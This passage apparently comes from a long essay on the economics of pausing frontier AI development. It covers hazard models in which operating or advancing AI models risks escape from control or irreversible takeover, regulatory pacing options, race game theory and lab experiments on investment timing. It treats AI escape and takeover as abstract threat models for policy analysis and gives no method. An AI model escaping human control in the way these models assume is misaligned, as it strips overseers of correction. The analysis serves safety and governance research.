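where F is capability on a scale from 0 to 1 and Ḟ is the speed at which it rises. The first term, h, is state hazard, the danger of operating a model at a given level. Every month that a model is in use, it has another chance to escape control. The second term is step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. These are Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state risk and transition risk, with each advance equally risky at any speed. Going slower throughout therefore helps only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge.

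The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period. At full speed, H is 1.386, which gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. About three quarters of H comes from the last three months.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the main numbers from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for slowing down American AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies use all their compute to serve customers. The second is to require minimum shares of compute for certain uses, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so a company that passed off capability work as safety work would be giving it to its competitors. The third is to let companies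 use AI models for AI research only once the models are, say, nine months old. The fourth is to limit risk directly, such as to 1 percent existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors working inside each company to estimate the risk. In August 2026 the group considered the fourth option ideal if regulators could do it well.

The group supposed, as an example, that an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It estimated that the fourth option could cut this to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. These numbers are judgments, and Gan notes that others give much lower ones. In surveys of AI researchers, for example, median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent.

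To estimate the productivity of safety research from these judgments, Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual safety share and no growth in compute, would result in the 40 percent risk. That requires research to remove 8.3 percent of later hazard a month, which he calls the fitted productivity. But the AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent for its fourth option, which would slow companies down mostly in the later, more dangerous months. When Gan simulated a monthly risk limit with the fitted productivity and the same year of delay, the risk fell only to 64.5 percent.

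Part of this gap may come from effects the simulation leaves out, such as the safer model designs and closer monitoring that the group expects from a risk limit. The rest suggests that the group thinks a month that comes late in development is worth more than it is in the model.

### What a month's pause is worth

Suppose that the lab stops advancing for a month, does safety research, and then carries on exactly as it would have done. The pause reduces total hazard by about

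v = mA − w.

Here m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of operating the present model while the lab waits. This is close to Binder's condition for launching superintelligence, except that the danger of waiting comes from the AI the lab already has. At the usual safety share m is 0.086, and the formulas give these values along the full-speed path:

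| Month | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard removed by research (mA) | Exposure while waiting (w) | Net value (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a month's pause turns negative at month 15.9. By then the lab has a dangerous model, and new knowledge has less hazard left to reduce. If the lab also moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause, a month is worth 0.255 at the start and stays worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

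The value of a month's pause falls slowly during the first year. At month 12 it is still three quarters of what it was at the start, and an increase of about 28 percent in the productivity of safety research by then would make up the difference. Research tools would therefore not have to improve very much to make delaying the pause worthwhile, at least for a short pause.

For a pause of δ months, the saving is v × (1 − e^(−mδ))/m. The second factor is less than δ because research lowers the hazard both during the pause and afterwards, which leaves less for each further month to remove. A twelve-month pause at the usual safety share saves about 7.5v.

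The formula assigns no value to what the research might reveal, because the lab in Gan's model always finishes. So a pause has no quasi-option value for that lab. A developer prepared to stop would gain more from a pause than v indicates.

### Learn, then replay

Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly hazard at or below 0.0492 for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The regulator also promises that the lab will reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. The regulator has to choose a rule before knowing how productive safety research is.

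Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. At the fitted productivity, with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12. If research is less than 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

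This minimum is too generous, since it leaves no compute for building anything. Gan looks for a workable policy and proposes "learn-then-replay". The lab spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, then repeats the full-speed path exactly, one year later. Compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the lab can put the other 87.5 percent into safety research.

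This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unclear whether it does. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent under the policy, compared with about 88 percent at full speed. At the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay reduces the risk from 75 percent in the full-speed benchmark to 2 percent.

Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two. The five-year loss is small because compute keeps growing, so most of the value comes after full service resumes at month 30. The plan assumes that compute doubles every six months even while the lab serves no customers for two and a half years. A private company would have trouble paying for this growth without revenue, unless investors or a government covered the cost.

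If the regulator can be sure that productivity is at least the fitted value, a version with a much smaller loss of services is enough. The lab learns for 7.5 months and then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, though still about half of those in the first two years, and the risk is 8 percent. Evidence about how well safety research works is therefore valuable, because it lets the regulator keep the same promises while customers lose less.

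### Pausing early or late

Later safety research may be more productive, because the lab can use stronger models to do it. It may also stay useful for longer, because methods developed on weak models may not work on strong ones. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability compute into safety research, then resumes the full-speed path where it left off.

| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if started at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
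|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Learning first is at least as good as any alternative unless research becomes more productive over time and early knowledge also fades. Even then, a lab that pauses immediately gets most of the benefit, with a risk of 30 percent compared with 27 percent for the best starting time.

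This result depends on the length of the pause. When early knowledge keeps its value, a 12-month pause at the start removes almost nine tenths of all later hazard, so more productive research has little left to remove. A one-month pause doesn't reach this limit. Under the same equations, if productivity triples and no knowledge fades, a one-month pause lowers risk by 6.5 points if it comes at the start and by 7.0 points if it comes around month 11. So for short pauses, rising productivity alone favors waiting, although the gain is small.

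A ceiling can also push the pause later. Suppose productivity triples, half of early knowledge fades, and the regulator sets a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month. A 12-month pause then satisfies the ceiling only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the lab pauses earlier, it doesn't learn enough to protect the final models, and if it pauses later, it has already broken the ceiling. At the original ceiling of 0.0492, no start date works.

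In August the AI Futures Project took the opposite view of timing. It criticized fixed limits on research compute because most of the delay they produce comes at low levels of capability, whereas "we care most about slowing down late into the intelligence explosion". It argued that going too fast is more dangerous at that stage, and that smarter AI systems make the extra time more valuable because they can help with alignment and governance. Bostrom's multiphase model, which includes a burst of safety progress once the actual system exists, relies on a similar idea.

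Gan's table already includes the group's second reason, and tripling productivity matters less there than one might expect. The productivity gain would matter more if stronger models made safety research ten or a hundred times as productive. Nobody has measured the gain, but one that large seems possible if AI systems can do most of the research themselves.

The first reason conflicts with the way Gan defines step hazard. If an advance is equally dangerous at any speed, slowing down the last three months makes it safer only by giving research more time. But if haste makes each advance more dangerous, because researchers skip tests or miss warning signs, slowing down the fastest stretch would also reduce the danger directly. It seems quite likely to me that companies work this way, which would strengthen the case for late delay.

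A third difference is how dangerous it is to hold an advanced model. In Gan's scenario, state hazard makes up half of the total at full speed, which is why late pauses eventually do harm. A lab that could lock a model away safely while studying it would risk much less by pausing late.

The two views on when to begin are closer than they appear. Gan's month 0 is the arrival of the Automated Coder, and the AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive slowing should start at roughly that point. Its members disagreed about whether to start sooner. The model can't settle that disagreement because it doesn't cover the time before the Automated Coder.

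By November the group had moved toward acting early. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wrote that companies should begin slowing down as soon as possible. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compared relying on blocking dangerous models to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. He also argued that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors under pressure would probably approve models they should block. But he acknowledged that it might be better to continue until AI can help secure companies' systems, and then pause.

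These arguments are mostly about whether a late pause would happen, and they can be right even if late research time is more valuable. In Gan's model, the lab always follows the rule. If there is an even chance that it would ignore a later pause, the 47.9 points in the table shrink to about 24 in expectation, and pausing immediately is clearly better.

### The four options in the model

Gan also simulated all four options, each using the full year of delay. He then repeated this for ten versions of the safety technology, which differ in how productive research is, how well knowledge lasts and whether danger continues after the takeoff period. Negative numbers mean the risk rises.

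| Option | Setting in the scenario | Fall in risk (points) | Range across the ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute to customers | 12 months, from month 10 | 12.3 | 6 to 17 |
| Minimum shares | 25% safety, 7.7% capability | 58.6 | 15 to 71 |
| Older models for AI research | 21 months old | 6.8 | −12 to 36 |
| Monthly risk limit | 1.6% per company | 10.5 | −24 to 74 |

Minimum shares do well because they move compute into safety research from the beginning. A 12-month pause that moves capability compute into safety research does almost as well, at 54.8 points. The risk limit has no effect until month 13, when the full-speed lab would first break it, and its results vary widely with the safety technology. If safety research is weak, the lab must advance slowly with a dangerous model for a long time, and even a low monthly hazard adds up. Thirty months at the hazard ceiling would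 give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, so a monthly limit alone guarantees little about the total risk.

The requirement to use older models has its largest effect late in the period, when state hazard is high. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, also slightly preferred limits on research compute, though they would ideally combine them with the age requirement. They expect the compute limit to slow progress immediately and the age requirement to have longer-term benefits.

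If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 points and the age requirement raises it by 16.8, but a 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7. The pause helps because compute keeps growing during it, so the lab passes through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. This benefit depends on the earlier assumption that going faster doesn't make each advance more dangerous.

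A lab can also do more safety research without delaying capability, by taking the compute from customers. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), limits how much customers may lose. Within that limit, doing safety research early with customers' compute cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the full-speed risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more. So under such a limit, a lab can get most of the available benefit by doing safety research early, without building more slowly.

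### Changing the assumptions

The two productivity limits are fairly stable in some tests but not in others. Each number below is relative to the productivity fitted for that version of the scenario.

| Version | No policy works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed takeoff of 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Full-speed risk of 5, 10 or 25 percent | 0.57 | 0.69 |
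| Research productivity triples | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of early knowledge fades | 0.49 | 1.07 |

The third row is less reassuring than it looks because Gan lowers the ceiling in step with the risk, so the required safety knowledge stays the same. He didn't test a lower risk with a fixed ceiling, which would be easier to satisfy. The last row is a more serious problem for learning first, because the policy then fails at the fitted productivity.

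A slower takeoff also changes the best start date. If the period lasts 36 months at full speed and half of early knowledge fades, the best start is month 21.3 even if research never becomes more productive, though this gains only about one point. If productivity also triples, the best start is month 26.1, which lowers risk by 50.0 points, compared with 43.8 for an immediate pause. The same slower takeoff raises the five-year cost of learn-then-replay from 13 to 43 percent because customers get nothing for four years.

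The division of compute matters less. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 19 percent on customers. Starting from that split, a lab replaying its development a year late would need 16 percent of its compute for capability research, compared with 12.5 percent in the main scenario.

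The fitted productivity is the weakest input. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability compute from January 2027 would delay the most dangerous stage by a year, which they think is most likely not enough to prevent a takeover. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. In Gan's scenario, a single year reduces the risk to 2 percent. If the forecasters' later judgment is right, real productivity is probably far below the value Gan derived from their earlier judgment, and it may be too low for any policy to keep both promises.

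Gan also assumes that regulators can measure the hazard and tell safety research from capability research, both of which are difficult. He doesn't weigh lost services against lives saved, or count patients who die while a treatment is delayed. In the main scenario, the danger ends when the takeoff period does, because Gan assumes that a top-level AI still under control can help align its successors.

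The 12-month deadline is based on how long a rival would need to catch up. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, which would outlast a lead of a few months. If so, the deadline may be too strict. The rival in the model also never speeds up or slows down in response to a pause.

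## Game theory: what a rival does to the value of waiting

Real rivals choose when to move, unlike the rival in Gan's model, and a developer that waits to do control research has to guess what they will do in the meantime. Game theory studies decisions like this, where each side's best choice depends on the other's. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither side would want to change if the other kept to its plan.

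### Preemption

*Preemption and rent equalization in the adoption of new technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) examines two firms that can each adopt a new technology, where the first to do so earns more. Suppose launching costs 140 today and the cost falls by 10 a year for nine years. The first firm to launch earns 100 and the other gains 20. A firm without a rival would wait nine years and gain 50, ignoring discounting.

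With a rival, each firm would rather launch just before year nine than let the other go first. The same is true at every earlier date when leading is worth more than the 20 that the follower gains. Preemption therefore brings the launch forward to year six, when it costs 80 and the leader also gains 20.

A race can also lead both rivals to wait. *Strategic delay in a real options model of R&D competition* (Weeds, 2002) studies two firms that can each start research toward the same patent. The patent's value fluctuates and nobody knows when the research will succeed, so the firm that starts first may still lose. If there is enough uncertainty, both firms wait, because starting would prompt the rival to start too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) repeats Weeds's comparison of the firms to marathon runners, who hold back together before the final sprint.

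### When a catastrophe ruins both sides

In Weeds's model, firms can lose only what they spend. Tan, in a paper first circulated in 2025, asks what happens when failure ruins both the leader and the follower, as many people fear could happen with AGI.

Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, and π the chance that the system is safe. If it isn't safe, each player loses D. The follower gets a share S of the prize. Leading and following are then worth

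L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A player prefers leading once L exceeds F, and the loss cancels out of that comparison. What remains is the preemption threshold, the prize at which the race ends in deployment:

V(preemption) = I / [(1 − 2S)π].

A player that looked only at its own gains and losses would deploy when L is above zero, which gives the survival threshold:

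V(survival) = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this range, a player expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first. A planner who counted both players' losses would set a still higher threshold, [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π.

For example, let deployment cost 8, let the system be safe with probability 0.8, and let the winner take everything:

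| Loss to each player (D) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 200 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| 400 | 10 | 110 | 210 |

If each player loses 100 in a catastrophe and the prize is 30, leading is worth −4 and following is worth −20. A larger catastrophe doesn't change the preemption threshold, but it widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

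Tan also lets safety improve with research time, following π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent and λ the rate of learning. If λ is 10 percent a year and the prize is fixed at 50, the race ends when π reaches 0.16, after 1.7 years, however large D is. With a loss of 100 each, a player who counted its own loss would break even after 12.7 years, and the planner after 17.8. Even these dates are early, because Tan leaves out the value of being able to wait. A planner who included it would wait past break-even, as in the investment models.

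The result gets worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a player believes its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Going first would then prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × D, which is 10 when D is 100. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the player would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. A larger catastrophe therefore gives each player more reason to go first.

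### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, since they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes two ways to change them. One is a penalty for the leader if its system is unsafe. Because only the leader pays it, the penalty doesn't cancel out, and setting it at 2D (200 in the example with a loss of 100 each) raises the preemption threshold to the planner's level.

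Nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan acknowledges, and nobody could collect it afterwards. Tan therefore proposes that developers post what they can in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. This is more practical than the figure of 2D suggests, because the formula assumes that developers pay the penalty only when the system is unsafe. If uncertified developers always forfeit the deposit, the deposit needs to be only 40 in the example, the expected loss to both players.

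The other remedy is to share the prize. The preemption threshold reaches the planner's level when the follower's share is

S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D],

or 42 percent in the example. At 50 percent nobody gains by going first, and each player would prefer the other to pay for deployment. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, on the grounds that people can recover benefits lost to delay. That isn't true of people who die during the delay. A winner with the dominance that Tan describes might also refuse to share.

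### Does holding back reduce the danger?

The cancellation holds only if the follower suffers the same ruin as the leader and its waiting doesn't make ruin less likely. Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much the second condition matters. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect peace, so waiting is worth about zero. The prize that would justify striking is then [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which is 35 in the example and rises with D.

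AI may lie somewhere in between. Suppose that if one player holds back, its rival deploys about three years later, when research has raised the chance of a safe system from 0.80 to 0.85. The follower's expected loss is then smaller than the leader's, and the preemption threshold rises from 10 to about 16 when D is 100, and to 35 when D is 400. So when one side's restraint gives research more time, the size of the catastrophe again affects the threshold.

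Tan also compares leading only with following, and leaves out the case where neither player deploys and both get zero. With a loss of 100 each and a prize of 30, a player who expects its rival to deploy should go first, but one who expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because leading is worth −4. Racing and mutual restraint are therefore both equilibria. With a prize of 50, leading is worth 12, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player deploys whatever the other does, and both end up worse off on average than if neither had. Raising the loss to 200 each moves the survival threshold to 60, and restraint becomes an equilibrium again.

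Tan describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation is in each state's own interest. Root (2026) concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

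Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already racing. This reply has some merit. If both players expect the prize to grow past 35, each may expect the other to deploy at that point and so prefer to deploy just before then. The same reasoning then applies at every lower prize down to 10, just as the launch in the earlier example moved forward to year six. So restraint lasts only if each player has some reason to think the other will hold back even when the prize is large.

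The disagreement affects what to expect from a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alarms everyone. Tan predicts that a warning shot would not slow the race unless it led to liability or prize-sharing, because D cancels out however high the estimate is. But if mutual restraint is possible, a higher estimate of D can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. A warning shot would then make an agreement easier to keep, though it wouldn't produce one by itself.

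### Firms that respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety advances at a fixed pace, slower than full-speed development. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk losing all future profits. Unlike Tan's players, the leader can reduce this risk by slowing down, and its rival can see it slow down and respond.

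Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 0.4 on a logarithmic scale (about 49 percent) and lowers its rival's by 0.2 (about 18 percent). Safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of it. The paper's formulas then give these outcomes:

| Hazard rate when capability is ahead of safety | Equilibria |
|---|---|
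| Below 10% a year | Racing |
| 10% to 20% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing |

The lower limit is what both firms gain in yearly profit growth by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper limit is what a firm gives up if it slows down alone. Between these limits, both firms prefer keeping pace with safety, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with 1.5 percent less than if it had raced.

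So a larger shared danger favors restraint here, the opposite of Tan's result, mainly because waiting now makes disaster less likely. The firms count only their own lost profits, so concern for anyone else would make restraint even easier. However, the model assumes both firms know where the safety threshold is, and real developers disagree widely about that.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that develops models internally for some time before its rival sees them can build a lead that the rival's response won't erase. With the profit figures above and a discount rate of 25 percent, pacing at a hazard rate of 15 percent can remain sustainable with a delay of up to about four years between development and disclosure. At 11 percent, the delay can be up to about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

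*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also models a case in which only further development is dangerous and a firm that stops can't start again. In this model, firms that see immediately when a rival stops will not race forever once the hazard is high enough, but firms that find out slowly may. With the same profit figures and discount rate and a hazard rate of 50 percent a year, racing until disaster is an equilibrium if a firm takes more than three years on average to notice that its rival has stopped.

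### More rivals and more information

Tan expects the cancellation to hold with any number of players, since the shared loss drops out of every pairwise comparison. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), however, models a race to build the first powerful AI in which teams can give up safety for speed. It finds that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

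Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. When the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though they expect to lose from achieving AGI.

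Armstrong and colleagues found that information can increase the danger too. A team that knows a rival is almost level with it has a reason to hurry, because any extra precaution could make it lose the race. This seems to conflict with the case for openness in the two models by Fudenberg and Koh, but in those models a team learns that its rival has stopped, which gives it a reason to stop as well.

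Even the second kind of information can do harm when trust is low. *Racing to Ruin* describes a case in which each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the time unit is a year, two willing firms can still stop together on an agreed date when detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average. When detection takes between 0.6 and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. When detection takes less than 0.6 years, a firm can accept the risk of stopping first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore prevent firms from stopping when they otherwise could have.

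### Pausing alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country to the 18-month takeoff model. The rival starts six months behind, and about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, this contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the rival takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

The leader therefore has time for a pause, but what the pause achieves depends on what happens after somebody finishes. Gan's main case assumes that the first country to reach the top level of AI can end the danger from the other's program. The alternative is that both programs run to completion. The global probability of catastrophe is then:

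| Policy | Danger ends with the first finisher | Both programs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader alone gives 5% of compute to capability and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader alone obeys a monthly risk limit | 97% | 99% |
| Leader alone uses older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

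Once a rival is included, the monthly limit and the requirement to use older models raise the risk above that of an open race. Both slow the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up and operate a dangerous model of its own. A rival strengthens the case for pausing early, because a late pause lengthens the time in which two dangerous systems exist.

### Why an agreement may not last

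If both countries pause, neither loses ground, but each could cheat. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country caught in time ends up in the open race. If p is the chance of being caught, compliance is better when

2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2,

so inspectors need only about a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance. But they have to catch it before the cheater draws level. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program that starts later gets there sooner:

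| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. After month 18.9 that cost exceeds the gain, and the agreement can no longer hold, even though the visible gap in capability hasn't changed. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its program after an alarm, the limit falls to month 10.9. For comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China.

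The closer a follower is to the leader in compute, the sooner it catches up. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement to begin at the original monitoring cost.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In the simulation it often wouldn't be, because a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still reach the top level first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

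A large shared danger gives both countries a reason to agree, but it can also weaken the threat that deters cheating. When Gan uses the takeoff model's own risks in place of the milder ones in the example, an open race is at first so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart it even after catching a cheater. The threat to restart isn't credible until safety research has made a race more survivable, and an agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a much lower risk, the countries gain so little from cooperating that an agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

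### When control-first survives competition

A developer can study control first without any agreement if the research takes less time than its rival needs to catch up. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would fit within a lead of a few months, but a year of research would not. The developer can also protect its lead by slowing the spread of ideas to its rival. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which ideas reach the rival lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Using the extra time for safety research lowers the risk from 29 to 18 percent, assuming that only the first developer to finish poses a danger.

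When the lead is too short, the developer needs evidence that its rivals are also holding back. Tan expects reliable verification to calm the early part of a race, because a leader can stop worrying about rivals that are far from deployment. But near the end, a country that sees its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan would therefore combine verification with prize-sharing to make losing the race less disastrous.

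Sharing safety results helps most when the rival's program will continue whatever the leader does. If both programs run to completion, a 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 94 percent risk. If the rival adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47 percent. Without the pause, the same sharing reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because there is less to share. In an agreement, a verified commitment by both countries to the same safety research extends the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5. But publication can also lead an impatient rival to launch sooner, as in Binder's model.

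Competition is the smallest obstacle to control research when the control method also speeds up development or improves the product. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier to control and more useful to customers. In the example based on Tan's payoffs, with a prize of 50 and a loss of 100 for each developer, a method that raises the chance of a safe system from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth 15 to the developer that deploys it: 5 from the larger expected prize and 10 from avoiding its own losses. Even a racing developer would fund such a method if it took no extra time. The method would also lower the preemption threshold from 10 to about 9, so it wouldn't slow the race.

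Faster safety research has a better effect when firms can respond to each other. In the first of Fudenberg and Koh's models, if safety advances at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, the hazard rate at which pacing becomes possible falls from 10 to 4 percent a year. The rate above which racing stops being an equilibrium falls from 20 to 8 percent. Firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth when safety advances faster, so a smaller danger is enough to deter them from racing.

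## Laboratory experiments and company data on waiting

The models so far describe how people should decide whether to take an irreversible step, or how they will decide if they calculate correctly. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by paying volunteers to make investment decisions on a screen and by studying when companies drill wells, close mines and build apartments.

### Learning to wait

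In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) gave each subject an investment opportunity whose value V moved randomly with an upward trend. A subject who invested received V minus a known cost C. The drawback of waiting was that the opportunity could expire at any moment and leave the subject with nothing. As in the investment models, the best plan is to wait until V first exceeds C by a certain margin.

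The working paper *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* reports that 69 subjects played 80 rounds each. The experiment had four versions, which differed in how long it was best to wait. In one of the two middle versions, the best plan was to invest when V reached 1.5 times the cost, and the opportunity lasted 29 seconds on average. In the version with the largest margin over cost, the best plan was to invest at 1.8 times the cost, and the opportunity lasted 67 seconds on average.

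In the version with a small margin, subjects invested at close to the optimal value. In the other three versions they invested too early, although they waited for higher values where the optimal value was higher. By the last 20 rounds, their average investment values had come close to the optimum. Oprea and colleagues think subjects learned from two mistakes, investing too soon and missing the chance altogether. Subjects reacted reliably to what an early investment had cost them. Their reactions to missed chances varied more from person to person but were stronger on average.

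*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010), a companion experiment on rivalry, shows roughly how large the early mistakes are. In the 2008 working paper, 72 students first played ten rounds alone, with costs between 50 and 80. For a student with the average cost of 65, the best plan was to invest at a value of about 98 in one version and 117 in the other. The median values at which students invested were about 80 and 87.

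These mistakes cost students little, because investing early also reduces the risk that the opportunity expires. Under the paper's formulas, a student with the average cost who invested at those medians could expect to earn only 16 to 18 percent less than with the best plan. Nobody could lose money in a round, since the software blocked any investment worth less than it cost.

### Paying for information

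In these experiments, subjects learned the value of the opportunity for free by watching the screen. A developer has to pay for control research, so its decision is closer to the one in *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019). Subjects in that study did not know how much their options were worth, and could choose at once or wait and buy more information. They bought too much information when it was expensive and too little when it was cheap. These errors cost them 10 to 25 percent of what they could have earned.

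If developers make the same errors, they will tend to underspend on the control research that the theory favors most. In the opening example, the research cost 5 and its information was worth 36, but a developer who behaved like these subjects might buy too little of it, or none.

People outside universities also seem to learn with practice. In *Does timing matter?*, Ihli, Maart-Noelck and Musshoff asked farmers to decide when to invest in an agricultural technology and when to give one up. Neither real options theory nor the ordinary investment test predicted their choices exactly, though some evidence favored real options theory. The farmers took more account of the value of waiting as they repeated the decision.

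### What rivals do to patience

After their ten rounds alone, the students in the companion experiment played 25 rounds in groups of three. Each knew only their own cost, and the first to invest took the whole payoff. The median investment value dropped to about 66 or 67 in both versions. The theory of preemption predicts this, since a player with a cost of 65 and two rivals should invest at no more than 70.

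Students playing alone waited longer in the version where waiting was worth more, but students facing rivals invested at about the same values in both versions. The student with the lowest cost won roughly 80 percent of the time, so the investment still usually went to whoever could profit most from it.

Practice had the opposite effect here from its effect on people playing alone. Students first invested when the value was about 7 or 8 points above their cost, close to the best margin for anyone using such a simple rule. The margin then shrank by about 0.1 points a round in one version and 0.2 in the other. When the students played alone again for a final ten rounds, Anderson and colleagues found results broadly like those of the first ten. The students therefore seem to have hurried because they had rivals, and to have stopped once the rivals were gone.

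The experiment doesn't test whether players would deploy at an expected loss, as they do in Tan's model. The students couldn't invest when the value of the investment was below its cost, so hurrying could only reduce their gain. Their total earnings were close to what the theory predicts for players who race optimally.

### Oil wells

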